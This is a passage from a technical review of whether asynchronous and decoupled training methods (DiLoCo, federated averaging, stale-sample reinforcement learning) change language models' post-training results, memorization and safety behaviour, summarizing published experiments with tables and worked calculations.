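The best evidence against a general problem comes from Google's work on Decoupled DiLoCo. The team gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models from its failure tests the same post-training, a lighter version of the Gemma 4 recipe. One model was trained with data-parallel training and no failures. The other two were trained with Decoupled DiLoCo, one without failures and one with the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips. Before post-training, the three models' average scores on text tests were within 0.3 points of one another. The table gives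 their scores afterwards, in percent.

| Test | Data-parallel | Decoupled, no failures | Decoupled, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (many languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

The team concluded that Decoupled DiLoCo does not harm post-training. That is fair as an overall judgement, but the models may still differ. On MMLU-Pro, both decoupled models scored about 3 points lower than the data-parallel one. The test has about 12,000 questions, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. In Thérien and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter runs, DiLoCo with 16 workers also scored 3 points lower than synchronous AdamW on MMLU, though its loss was higher too. But if the decoupled models knew less in general, they should also have scored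 lower on GMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, and they did not.

The mathematics scores differ more, with the decoupled models ahead, but the two decoupled models were 6.7 points apart from each other. Failures may have caused that gap, or scores on this test may vary widely between runs. The team reports only one post-trained model for each condition, which is too few to tell. On HumanEval, the difference between 22.0 and 22.6 is one problem.

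Decoupled DiLoCo contrasts its result with the nanochat experiment, noting that the nanochat model was already worse in pretraining. It argues that a distributed method has to match data-parallel training at that stage because post-training does not close a gap in quality. The nanochat figures fit the claim about pretraining. The three Google models can't be used to test the claim about post-training, since there was hardly any gap to close.

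Google's result shows that local updates don't always harm later fine-tuning, even when the workers are asynchronous. It doesn't explain what happened with nanochat. The Google models had about nine times as many parameters, and the workers synchronized each part of the network every 24 steps instead of every 100. The test could therefore have missed a harmful effect that occurs only in small models or with long intervals between synchronizations.

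Similar scores after fine-tuning are also weak evidence if the test cannot detect differences in pretraining. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 small models pretrained by federated averaging with one pretrained centrally on the same data. All had 16 million parameters. The central model had a perplexity of 89, and the federated models ranged from 216 to 384. But after full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the central model scored 51.9 and the federated models scored between 50.0 and 53.1.

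When Großer and colleagues fine-tuned five models with random weights and no pretraining, the models scored 50.9 to 52.6 on GLUE. Pretraining had made no visible difference to GLUE scores at this size, so the test could not show whether federated pretraining was any worse, despite the huge difference in perplexity. Freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small output layer did not recover the ranking by perplexity either. Measuring how well the models predicted GLUE's text, without any fine-tuning, came much closer to that ranking.

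### Models pretrained across the internet

Two much larger runs show that models pretrained with infrequent synchronization can improve considerably with fine-tuning. Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens in late 2024. Thirty contributors supplied the machines, which were spread across North America, Europe and Asia and synchronized every 100 steps. Fine-tuning raised the model's MMLU score from 37.5% to 49.9% and its GSM8K score from 8.1% to 38.6%. LLaMA2-13B-chat, a somewhat larger model that Meta had pretrained centrally on twice as much text, scored 53.5% on MMLU and 37.2% on GSM8K.

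INTELLECT-1 improved during fine-tuning with the same synchronization interval as the nanochat experiment, so that interval does not necessarily prevent a model from learning at that stage. But its fine-tuning was unusually thorough. The developers carried out 16 supervised runs and eight runs of preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and then made 16 merges of the resulting models. They also trained INTELLECT-1 to imitate the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-405B, a model 40 times its size. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the quality of the larger model, or from choosing the best of many attempts.

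The other run produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, while an automated validator chose which contributions to use. The workers took 30 local steps per round and sent only the largest values in their outer gradients, compressed to two bits each. Lidin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model centrally on 14.8 billion tokens. They compared it with K2-Chat, which has 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, both pretrained in ordinary data centres. Scores are in percent.

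| Test | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 67.9 | 63.1 |
| IFEval | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| GSM8K | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| BBH | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |

Covenant-72B-Chat was best at following instructions and at competition mathematics, and worst at the reasoning tasks in BBH. These results should not be attributed to the distributed pretraining. The two centrally pretrained models are 27 points apart on GSM8K, so differences in training text and fine-tuning can easily produce gaps of this size. Instruction data also made up about 27% of the text in the last phase of Covenant-72B's pretraining, which may have helped the chat model follow instructions on IFEval.

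A true control for either model would be a synchronously trained model with the same architecture and training text, fine-tuned in the same way. Neither team trained one, and a control for Covenant-72B would have needed roughly as much computation as the original. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that even their comparisons of base models are "not fully controlled". In small-scale experiments on the same data, they found that models trained with their method did better than models trained with AdamW on MMLU and two sets of science questions, but they do not report fine-tuning those small models.

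## Reinforcement learning on samples from an older model

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model a policy because it sets the probability of each next token. Many systems now run this training asynchronously, with some machines generating answers from an older policy while others update the current one.

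### Why generation holds up training

A language model writes one token at a time, and a reasoning model can write tens of thousands before reaching an answer. Synchronous training generates a batch of answers, trains on it and then generates the next, so every machine waits for the longest answer. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to remove this wait. In an example from their slides, most answers in a batch take ten minutes and one takes two hours.

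Adding chips helps little, because a chip generates efficiently only when it works on many answers at once, and spreading a batch over more chips leaves each with too few. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the output of one chip running a 7-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to about 128. The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) causes another delay, because it samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the group's average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the trainer therefore has to wait for the whole group.

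AReaL uses three quarters of its chips to generate samples and the rest to train. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way finished in 25.4 hours and scored 63.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. The synchronously trained version took 57.7 hours and scored 63.0%.

The arrangement also suits machines that are far apart, since generators send back text, which is far smaller than a gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that longer gaps between weight transfers would make it easier to use several data centres. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained through globally decentralized reinforcement learning, which also requires checks on the remote generators.

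Asynchronous execution can avoid producing old samples. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), generation and training overlap, but every answer comes from the current policy. The weights therefore can't change until the last answer in a batch arrives, so some waiting remains.

### Stale gradients and stale samples

Asynchronous SGD applies gradients computed at old weights. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer usually computes the gradient at the current weights, but uses answers sampled from an older policy. These answers are off-policy samples, and their staleness is the number of updates between the policy that generated them and the policy being trained.

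For a question x and an answer y with reward R, the basic policy-gradient rule moves the weights along

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely. The rule points in the right direction on average only if the answers come from the current policy. Pretraining does not have this problem, because its text comes from a fixed collection that does not depend on the weights.

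Suppose the older policy answered a question correctly 20% of the time and the current one does so 40% of the time. The old answers suggest an average reward of 0.2, but the true figure is now 0.4. The importance ratio corrects this by weighting each answer by

r = π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

Correct answers get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and wrong ones 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted average reward is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which matches the current model's average reward.

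### Why full correction is noisy

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its importance ratio is the product of the token ratios. Small changes in token probabilities change this ratio most when they all go in the same direction. For a 500-token answer, the ratio is 1.02^500, or about 20,000, if every token is 2% more likely under the new policy, and about 1/24,000 if every token is 2% less likely. If half the tokens are 2% more likely and half are 2% less likely, the ratio is about 0.9.

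The ratios average 1 over the old policy's answers, so at most one answer in 20,000 can have a ratio of 20,000 or more. Most batches contain no such answer and miss its contribution, while a batch that does contain one consists of little else. The effective sample size measures this imbalance. For weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw²

If 99 answers each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 20,000, the effective sample size is 1.01, so the batch of 100 answers is worth about as much as one answer.

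Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few answers dominated the updates when models trained on very stale samples in mathematics, reasoning and tool use. A collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicted noisier gradients. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses the baseline that minimizes gradient noise. Training with this method stayed stable with samples 128 updates old.

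### Clipping and the bias it introduces

Most systems accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO modifies, uses a separate ratio r for each token and maximizes

min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected, and the clip function limits r to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing once it is more than 20% more likely than before, because raising its probability further no longer increases the objective. A token in a bad answer stops contributing once it is more than 20% less likely than before.

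Clipping therefore removes tokens whose probabilities have already moved in the desired direction, which biases the gradient from the remaining tokens. A simple cap on the weights has a similar effect. In the example with 20% and 40%, capping the weight of correct answers at 1.5 gives an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.4.

Token ratios also leave out part of the correction, because each one corrects for the choice of the next token but not for how likely the new policy was to write the text before it. In the 500-token example, every ratio is 1.02, well inside the clipping range, so PPO treats the answer almost as if the new policy had written it, even though the full ratio is 20,000.

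A single clipping range also applies to tokens of very different ages. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues that a narrow range limits learning from most tokens, while a wide one lets the policy change as much on the stalest tokens as on reliable ones. Its method tightens one side of the range for stale tokens only.

The advantage can be out of date too. Suppose an old policy got two of eight answers right and the current one would get six right. GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 in the old group but would get only 0.58 in a fresh one, so the trainer gives it three times as much weight as it should, on a problem the model now usually solves. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the weights on old samples and the advantages, in a version of PPO that learns to predict rewards. It remained stable with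 samples 64 updates old and trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. Most of the asynchronous methods it was tested against collapsed late in training on search tasks.

Capping importance ratios causes bias, but this bias shrinks if the trainer applies the cap to whole groups of answers. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) rescales a group only if its average importance ratio exceeds a cap. The average is usually close to 1 in a large group, so the cap rarely applies and the bias disappears as groups grow.

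### How much staleness training tolerates

The first careful tests on language models used short answers. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They generated enough summaries for N updates at a time, so the last update in each round used samples N−1 updates old. With PPO, N = 2 did almost as well as N = 1, but quality fell steadily as N rose to 64. Online DPO, an algorithm that compares a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, tolerated staleness best, and larger policies tolerated more of it.

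They then ran real asynchronous training with online DPO, using samples one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, the same as the synchronous version, and trained in 38% less time. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. According to Fu and colleagues, early asynchronous systems for reasoning models, including INTELLECT-2, also used samples at most one or two steps old.

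AReaL allows longer delays, but its controller stops sending out new questions when generation gets more than a set number of batches ahead of training. Ordinary PPO uses clipping to keep the new policy close to the one that wrote the answers, which holds the new policy back if that older policy is weak. AReaL's version, decoupled PPO, clips around a recent policy instead and uses a separate ratio to correct for the age of the answers. Fu and colleagues tested both versions of PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with scores given as percentages.

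| Maximum staleness | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled PPO | MATH 500, ordinary PPO | MATH 500, decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | 42.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Decoupled PPO lost little up to a staleness of 8. With no limit, it lost five points on AIME but only one on the easier MATH 500, so an easy test can understate the loss. Ordinary PPO with a limit of 4 did worse than with no limit and ended below the model's starting score of 29.3% on AIME. Each setting had only one run, so this probably reflects a collapse in that run rather than a limit of 4 being especially harmful. Staleness in this table counts training steps, each containing several updates, so it is not directly comparable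 with the figures in other papers.

PipelineRL keeps samples fresher by replacing the generators' weights mid-answer. Generation pauses briefly to load the new weights and then continues the same answer, so its early tokens come from an older policy than its late ones. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 1,000 updates and compared PipelineRL with a conventional scheme that generates enough answers for G updates at a time. With G at 8 or 16, the conventional scheme learned as much per answer as PipelineRL. With G at 32 it learned more slowly and became unstable, and at 64 it diverged. PipelineRL reached the same reward in about half the time the conventional scheme needed with G at 32.

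Some of PipelineRL's tokens were more than 50,000 answers (about 49 updates) out of date, which is staler than any in the stable conventional runs. Its effective sample size was still close to that of the conventional run with G = 8, because the later tokens in each answer were much fresher. Maximum staleness is therefore a poor guide to how much the samples differ from what the current policy would generate.

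*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) makes a related distinction between staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer and staleness that builds up while the answer waits for the trainer. Its method counts the waiting time in full but gives the writing time less weight if the policy has changed little on the text already written.

### Aligned gradients before a collapse

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign in the gradients. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with GRPO on mathematics problems. Training was stable with fresh samples. When the samples were 8, 16 and 32 updates old, reward and accuracy rose at first, then fell abruptly at around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, and did not recover.

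They measured the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before it, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In synchronous training, the similarity stayed close to zero. It jumped at around step 180 with samples 8 updates old, and began rising at step 80 with samples 16 updates old. Both changes came well before the collapse.

To explain this, they split the gradient g(t) into three parts:

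g(t) = ∇L(w(t)) + b(t) + noise

The first part is the true gradient of the objective L, and b(t) is the bias from stale samples, which does not average out over batches. For small movements of the weights, the bias is roughly

b(t) ≈ B(w(t) − w(t−τ))

where the matrix B converts a movement of the weights into an error in the gradient. The movement is the sum of the last τ steps, so past gradients feed into the current one. If B reinforces the movement, the bias pushes the weights further the same way, which makes the next movement longer and the next bias larger. The outdated advantages in the GRPO example could do this, because the trainer keeps pushing as if the model had not improved. If B opposed the movement, the bias would act as a brake.

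The mathematics supports this account only in part. Xu and colleagues assume that B reinforces recent steps, citing the alignment they observed. In their convergence bound, a larger bias weakens the guarantee, but the alignment term is subtracted, which strengthens it. The proof therefore does not show that alignment causes collapse. That claim depends on the feedback argument and the timing in the experiments.

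Their remedy, gradient alignment control (GAC), checks the size of the similarity at every update:

1. If it is at most 0.05, the trainer applies the gradient unchanged.
2. If it is between 0.05 and 0.3, the trainer shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one.
3. If it is 0.3 or more, the trainer skips the update.

For example, suppose the previous gradient points along (1, 0) and the new one is (0.20, 0.98), which gives a similarity of 0.2. GAC multiplies the first component by 0.05/0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the gradient becomes (0.05, 0.98).

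The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics tests, in percent. All runs except the synchronous ones used samples 16 updates old. The third column of scores shows the better of two earlier corrections, M2PO and BAPO, which modify the clipping.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Stale GRPO | Best earlier correction | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
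| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

GAC recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. But every run used the same learning rate, so the comparison does not show how well stale GRPO would have done with a lower one. The tests cover only math problems with checkable answers, and Xu and colleagues leave instruction-following and tool use to later work.

### Staleness and the learning rate

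*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with GAC, varied both quantities. The generators fetched new weights every S updates, so the samples were between 0 and S−1 updates old. The study trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters without correcting for staleness. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

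| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on S times the learning rate. Doubling S halves the highest stable learning rate, much as doubling the delay does in ordinary gradient descent. The number of updates before an unstable run collapses depends only on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubles that number, so an unstable run may look stable in a short test and collapse later. Four runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 with even lower learning rates stayed stable for about 1,400 updates, so a low enough learning rate does more than postpone collapse.

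The exact agreement across each row is less precise than it looks. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generators fetched new weights, so the earliest possible figure at S = 32 is 32. Most settings were also run only once. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, training collapsed earlier with staler samples at the same learning rate. The two studies used different models and defined staleness and collapse differently, and neither resolves the disagreement.

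The limit also varies between systems. In Piché and colleagues' conventional run with G at 16, the product of G and the learning rate was five times the level at which the Llama models collapsed, but training stayed stable for 1,000 updates. That run used a different model, larger batches and importance weights. Song and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the limit separately for each model and setup.

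Their results also weaken the case for using gradient alignment as a warning of collapse. Close to the stability limit, the similarity between gradients first fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only around the collapse. This may be because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so many weights could move steadily in one direction while contributing little to the raw gradients, from which the similarity is computed. Low similarity therefore doesn't prove that a run is safe, though GAC may still work in such cases because it acts at every step and doesn't need a long warning.

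Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy, though it can use up the time that asynchronous training saves. Better algorithms may avoid that trade-off. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, with fewer samples. Staleness is therefore a problem partly because the algorithms in use were designed for fresh samples.

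### Distance from the starting model, reward errors and diversity

Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarization experiment helps show whether stale runs learned something different or only learned less. They tracked how often a large "gold" reward model, standing in for human judgement, preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones, and how far the trained model had moved from its starting point. For PPO, the runs with N from 1 to 64 all followed the same curve of win rate against distance, but the staler runs moved along it more slowly.

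This result also bears on reward errors. The policy learned from a smaller reward model, an imperfect copy of the gold one. A policy that exploited the copy's mistakes would move away from its starting point without winning more often. Staleness did not lower the win rate at a given distance from the starting model. However, two ways of using idle chips, training several times on each batch and generating four answers but keeping only the best and worst, moved the policy further from the starting model for the same win rate.

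These measurements come from small models writing short summaries. Most of the later experiments use mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. This leaves fewer reward errors to exploit, so those experiments provide little evidence about this risk.

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured distance from the starting model by that model's perplexity on the trained model's summaries. A policy that always wrote the same few likely summaries would score as close to the starting model, even though it had changed a great deal, so the measure cannot show whether stale samples make answers less varied. Fu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues sampled many answers to each AIME problem but reported average accuracy, which doesn't show this either.

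Samples from an older policy may preserve kinds of answer that the current one has nearly abandoned, but updates that push in the same direction could repeatedly reinforce the same few answers. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) deliberately use a varied store of old samples to help a model explore, including in automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Their training objective was designed for such samples, so any benefit may not carry over to PPO or GRPO.

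Staleness could also affect the length of answers, because long answers take longer to write and are usually older when they reach the trainer. Noukhovitch and colleagues' chatbots averaged 291 tokens per answer with asynchronous training and 286 without, but their limit was 1,024 tokens. The effect could be larger in reasoning models. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that updates the weights in the middle of an answer and discards any answer written by too many successive policies. This rule would mostly remove long answers, which may come from the hardest problems, and could teach the model to reason more briefly. Comparing answer lengths and accuracy on hard problems with and without the rule would test this.

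## Evidence on behaviour that matters for safety

Nobody appears to have trained matched models synchronously and asynchronously and compared how often they refuse harmful requests, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, or how much training text they memorize. Two searches of arXiv, limited to papers since January 2025, found no such study. One was for comparisons of DiLoCo with data-parallel training on safety, refusals, calibration and memorization, and the other was for work on asynchronous training and memorization. Neither search included honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resistance to harmful fine-tuning by name, and neither covered the wider web, so a relevant experiment may exist.

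Published comparisons mostly report loss or scores on mathematics. *AsyncMesh* (2026) removes waiting both within a pipeline and between copies of the model. It reports a perplexity of 19.53 for a 1-billion-parameter model, against 19.62 for synchronous training. In reinforcement learning, *MOLT* (2026) reports an average accuracy on five mathematics tests of 48.80% with asynchronous training and 48.91% with synchronous training. *Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash system, also finds minimal differences on mathematics. Models that match on these measures could still differ in which requests they refuse.

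A controlled comparison of how asynchronous training affects safety behaviour is missing, but OpenAI has run a similar experiment on a different question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models with the same architecture, pretraining text and post-training recipe that differ only in the type of safety training. A test of asynchronous training would also hold the safety training fixed and change only how the machines share the work.

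### The spread between identical runs

Such a test would also need several runs of each method, because models trained by the same method can behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On the standard test, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

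These 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that mostly matches words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss, with a barrier of higher loss between them. So models with equal test accuracy can behave differently depending on which solution training reaches. Delay and local steps can change the solution, but nobody has shown that they move language models between basins like these.

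D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They fine-tuned five BERT models, pretrained with different seeds, 20 times each. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between the models' judgements and the real gender balance of occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and was only weakly related to accuracy. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected this correlation. They conclude that the results of stress-testing one model can't be taken as results about its training method in general.

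Newer language models also vary with the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was stable across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models with different seeds agree less reliably on rare tokens than on common ones.

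Safety scores also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small chat models on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each setting. In the most extreme case, two seeds produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of harmful requests. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that scores for cognitive biases varied more between fine-tuning seeds than MMLU scores did.

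*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best point of comparison for refusals. The researchers took 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and applied the same safety training to each in two separate runs, producing 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around refusals. They then measured how closely the prompts that worked on one model matched those that worked on another.

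| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor seed | 0.779 |

The second row comes from one dataset, and the others are averages over all 25. Repeating a run with the same seed made the models only slightly more alike, because small numerical differences between GPU computations were enough to change the result of training. If a synchronous and an asynchronous model trained on the same data correlated at 0.81, they would have noticeably different weaknesses, but no more so than two synchronous models.

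A single model gives a poor estimate of how often models trained by the same method fail to refuse. Chang and colleagues put the standard error of a one-model estimate at 3.44 percentage points. If asynchronous runs vary as much as synchronous ones, a comparison of one model from each method has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points. Three pretraining runs per method would reduce the margin to 5.5 points, and about 23 would be needed to reduce it to 2 points.

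These numbers may not carry over to larger models. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so it gave an average failure rate of 53%, compared with a corrected estimate of 28%. The dependence on the pretraining run still seems real, since it also appeared when people labelled the answers from four models.

### Memorization under averaging

Researchers have directly compared local updates with ordinary training on only one safety-relevant behaviour, memorization. They usually plant canaries, which are made-up phrases, in the training data and check whether the model reproduces them. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this test and found that models memorize rare details while their test loss is still falling, so a falling test loss doesn't rule out memorization.

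In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) planted 90 canary phrases in posts from a programming forum and trained a model with 1.3 million parameters. They compared SGD with federated averaging, first on shuffled text and then on text grouped by author. The table gives the largest-batch runs, all of which made 100 passes through the data. A canary counts as "preferred" if the model gave it a higher probability than any of 2 million random phrases, and as "extracted" if the model completed it from its first word.

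| Data | Method | Preferred | Extracted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | SGD | 53 | 43 | 61.1 |
| Shuffled | Federated averaging | 65 | 58 | 57.3 |
| Grouped by author | SGD | 51 | 39 | 61.3 |
| Grouped by author | Federated averaging | 26 | 2 | 58.2 |

Federated averaging increased memorization when the text was shuffled and sharply reduced it when the text was grouped. The increase may only mean that the model had learned more, since its perplexity was also lower. But learning less can't explain the decrease, because federated averaging also had the lower perplexity when the text was grouped.

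A small calculation suggests why grouping matters. Suppose learning a phrase requires one weight to move from 0 to 1, and only one of eight workers has the phrase in its data. Each local step covers half of the remaining distance. After ten steps that worker's weight has almost stopped moving, at 0.999, and averaging it with the seven workers' weights that haven't moved gives 0.12. In synchronous training the phrase's gradient is an eighth as strong at each step, but it keeps moving the weight through all ten steps, to 0.48. If all eight workers have the phrase, both methods reach 0.999. Over many rounds the gap between the methods closes, unless the other workers' data push the weight back, in which case the gap can become permanent.

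Results for large language models are less consistent. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with three participants. They checked its output for ordinary training text, including paraphrases, rather than for planted canaries. With federated averaging, a smaller share of prompts produced such text for summarization (0.43% against 0.56%), but a larger share did for dialogue (3.99% against 3.42%) and question answering (2.92% against 2.15%). They attribute the difference from the 2020 result to testing ordinary text instead of canaries.

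Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, planted medical records in the data of three participants. Federated training mostly reduced memorization compared with central training, but slightly increased it in Llama 2 7B. The team tuned a separate learning rate for each participant but only one for central training, which complicates the comparison. Training a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole network cut memorization in federated training by up to a factor of ten.

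Applying these results to DiLoCo requires extrapolation. The 2020 experiment averaged updates from hundreds or thousands of users with about 2,000 words each, and the later experiments fine-tuned models on small datasets for a few rounds. DiLoCo pretraining uses a handful of workers with billions of tokens each, and usually shuffles the text among them. If the calculation above captures the main mechanism, shuffled DiLoCo should memorize about as much as synchronous training at equal loss, but less of any text that only one worker holds.

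### Averaging weights after safety training

DiLoCo averages weights in every round, so research on model merging, which combines the weights of finished models, offers some indirect evidence. The analogy is loose because merged models have usually trained separately to the end, while DiLoCo's workers restart from shared weights every round and can repair damage caused by averaging.

Averaging the weights of several models can weaken safety training if one of the models never had it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had made the models badly overconfident. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.02 to 0.53. Blending recovered much of the lost calibration, often without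 reducing accuracy, but the output became more toxic as the pretrained model's share grew. Weight averaging can therefore change calibration and safety while test accuracy stays about the same. In ordinary DiLoCo fine-tuning, though, every worker trains on safety examples, so the average doesn't include a model without safety training.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that several popular merging techniques can also spread bad behaviour from one model to the merged model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, instead used merging to make specialist models safer, by adding in the weight changes from alignment training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model's safety may be uneven across levels of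 capability, which an overall score would hide.

The merging rule also matters. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports similar results from two versions of linear averaging, but TIES, a rule designed to resolve conflicts between the models' changes, sometimes increased harmfulness. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also combines weight changes, so it could plausibly affect safety training, but no published test compares outer optimizers on refusals.

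*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest analogy to workers with different data. It compared merging separate models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with training on the pooled data. It found merging better overall, and its own merging method gained 2 to 5% over pooling. Splitting up safety data therefore doesn't have to weaken its effect. But that method filters and reweights the models' changes before combining them, whereas DiLoCo takes a plain average.

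In federated fine-tuning, some participants' data may be much less safe than others'. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that participants with unaligned data can significantly compromise the shared model's safety, and that further safety training by the server can repair the damage. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes existing defences as often unstable on large language models. These findings are evidence about the effects of data more than of averaging. Fraser and colleagues cite work in which a small share of harmful examples also damaged the safety of a centrally trained model. In federated training, however, the server cannot read the examples and remove them.

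### Rare behaviour, safety training and data

The strongest reason for concern is that a large change in rare behaviour barely changes the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to refusals of some unusual kind of request, and a training method raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The model would then give the right token about a seventh of its former probability, but the average loss would rise by only 0.00002, a fiftieth of the noise between runs that Zmushko and colleagues measured. The change would not show up in benchmarks of knowledge and common sense either.

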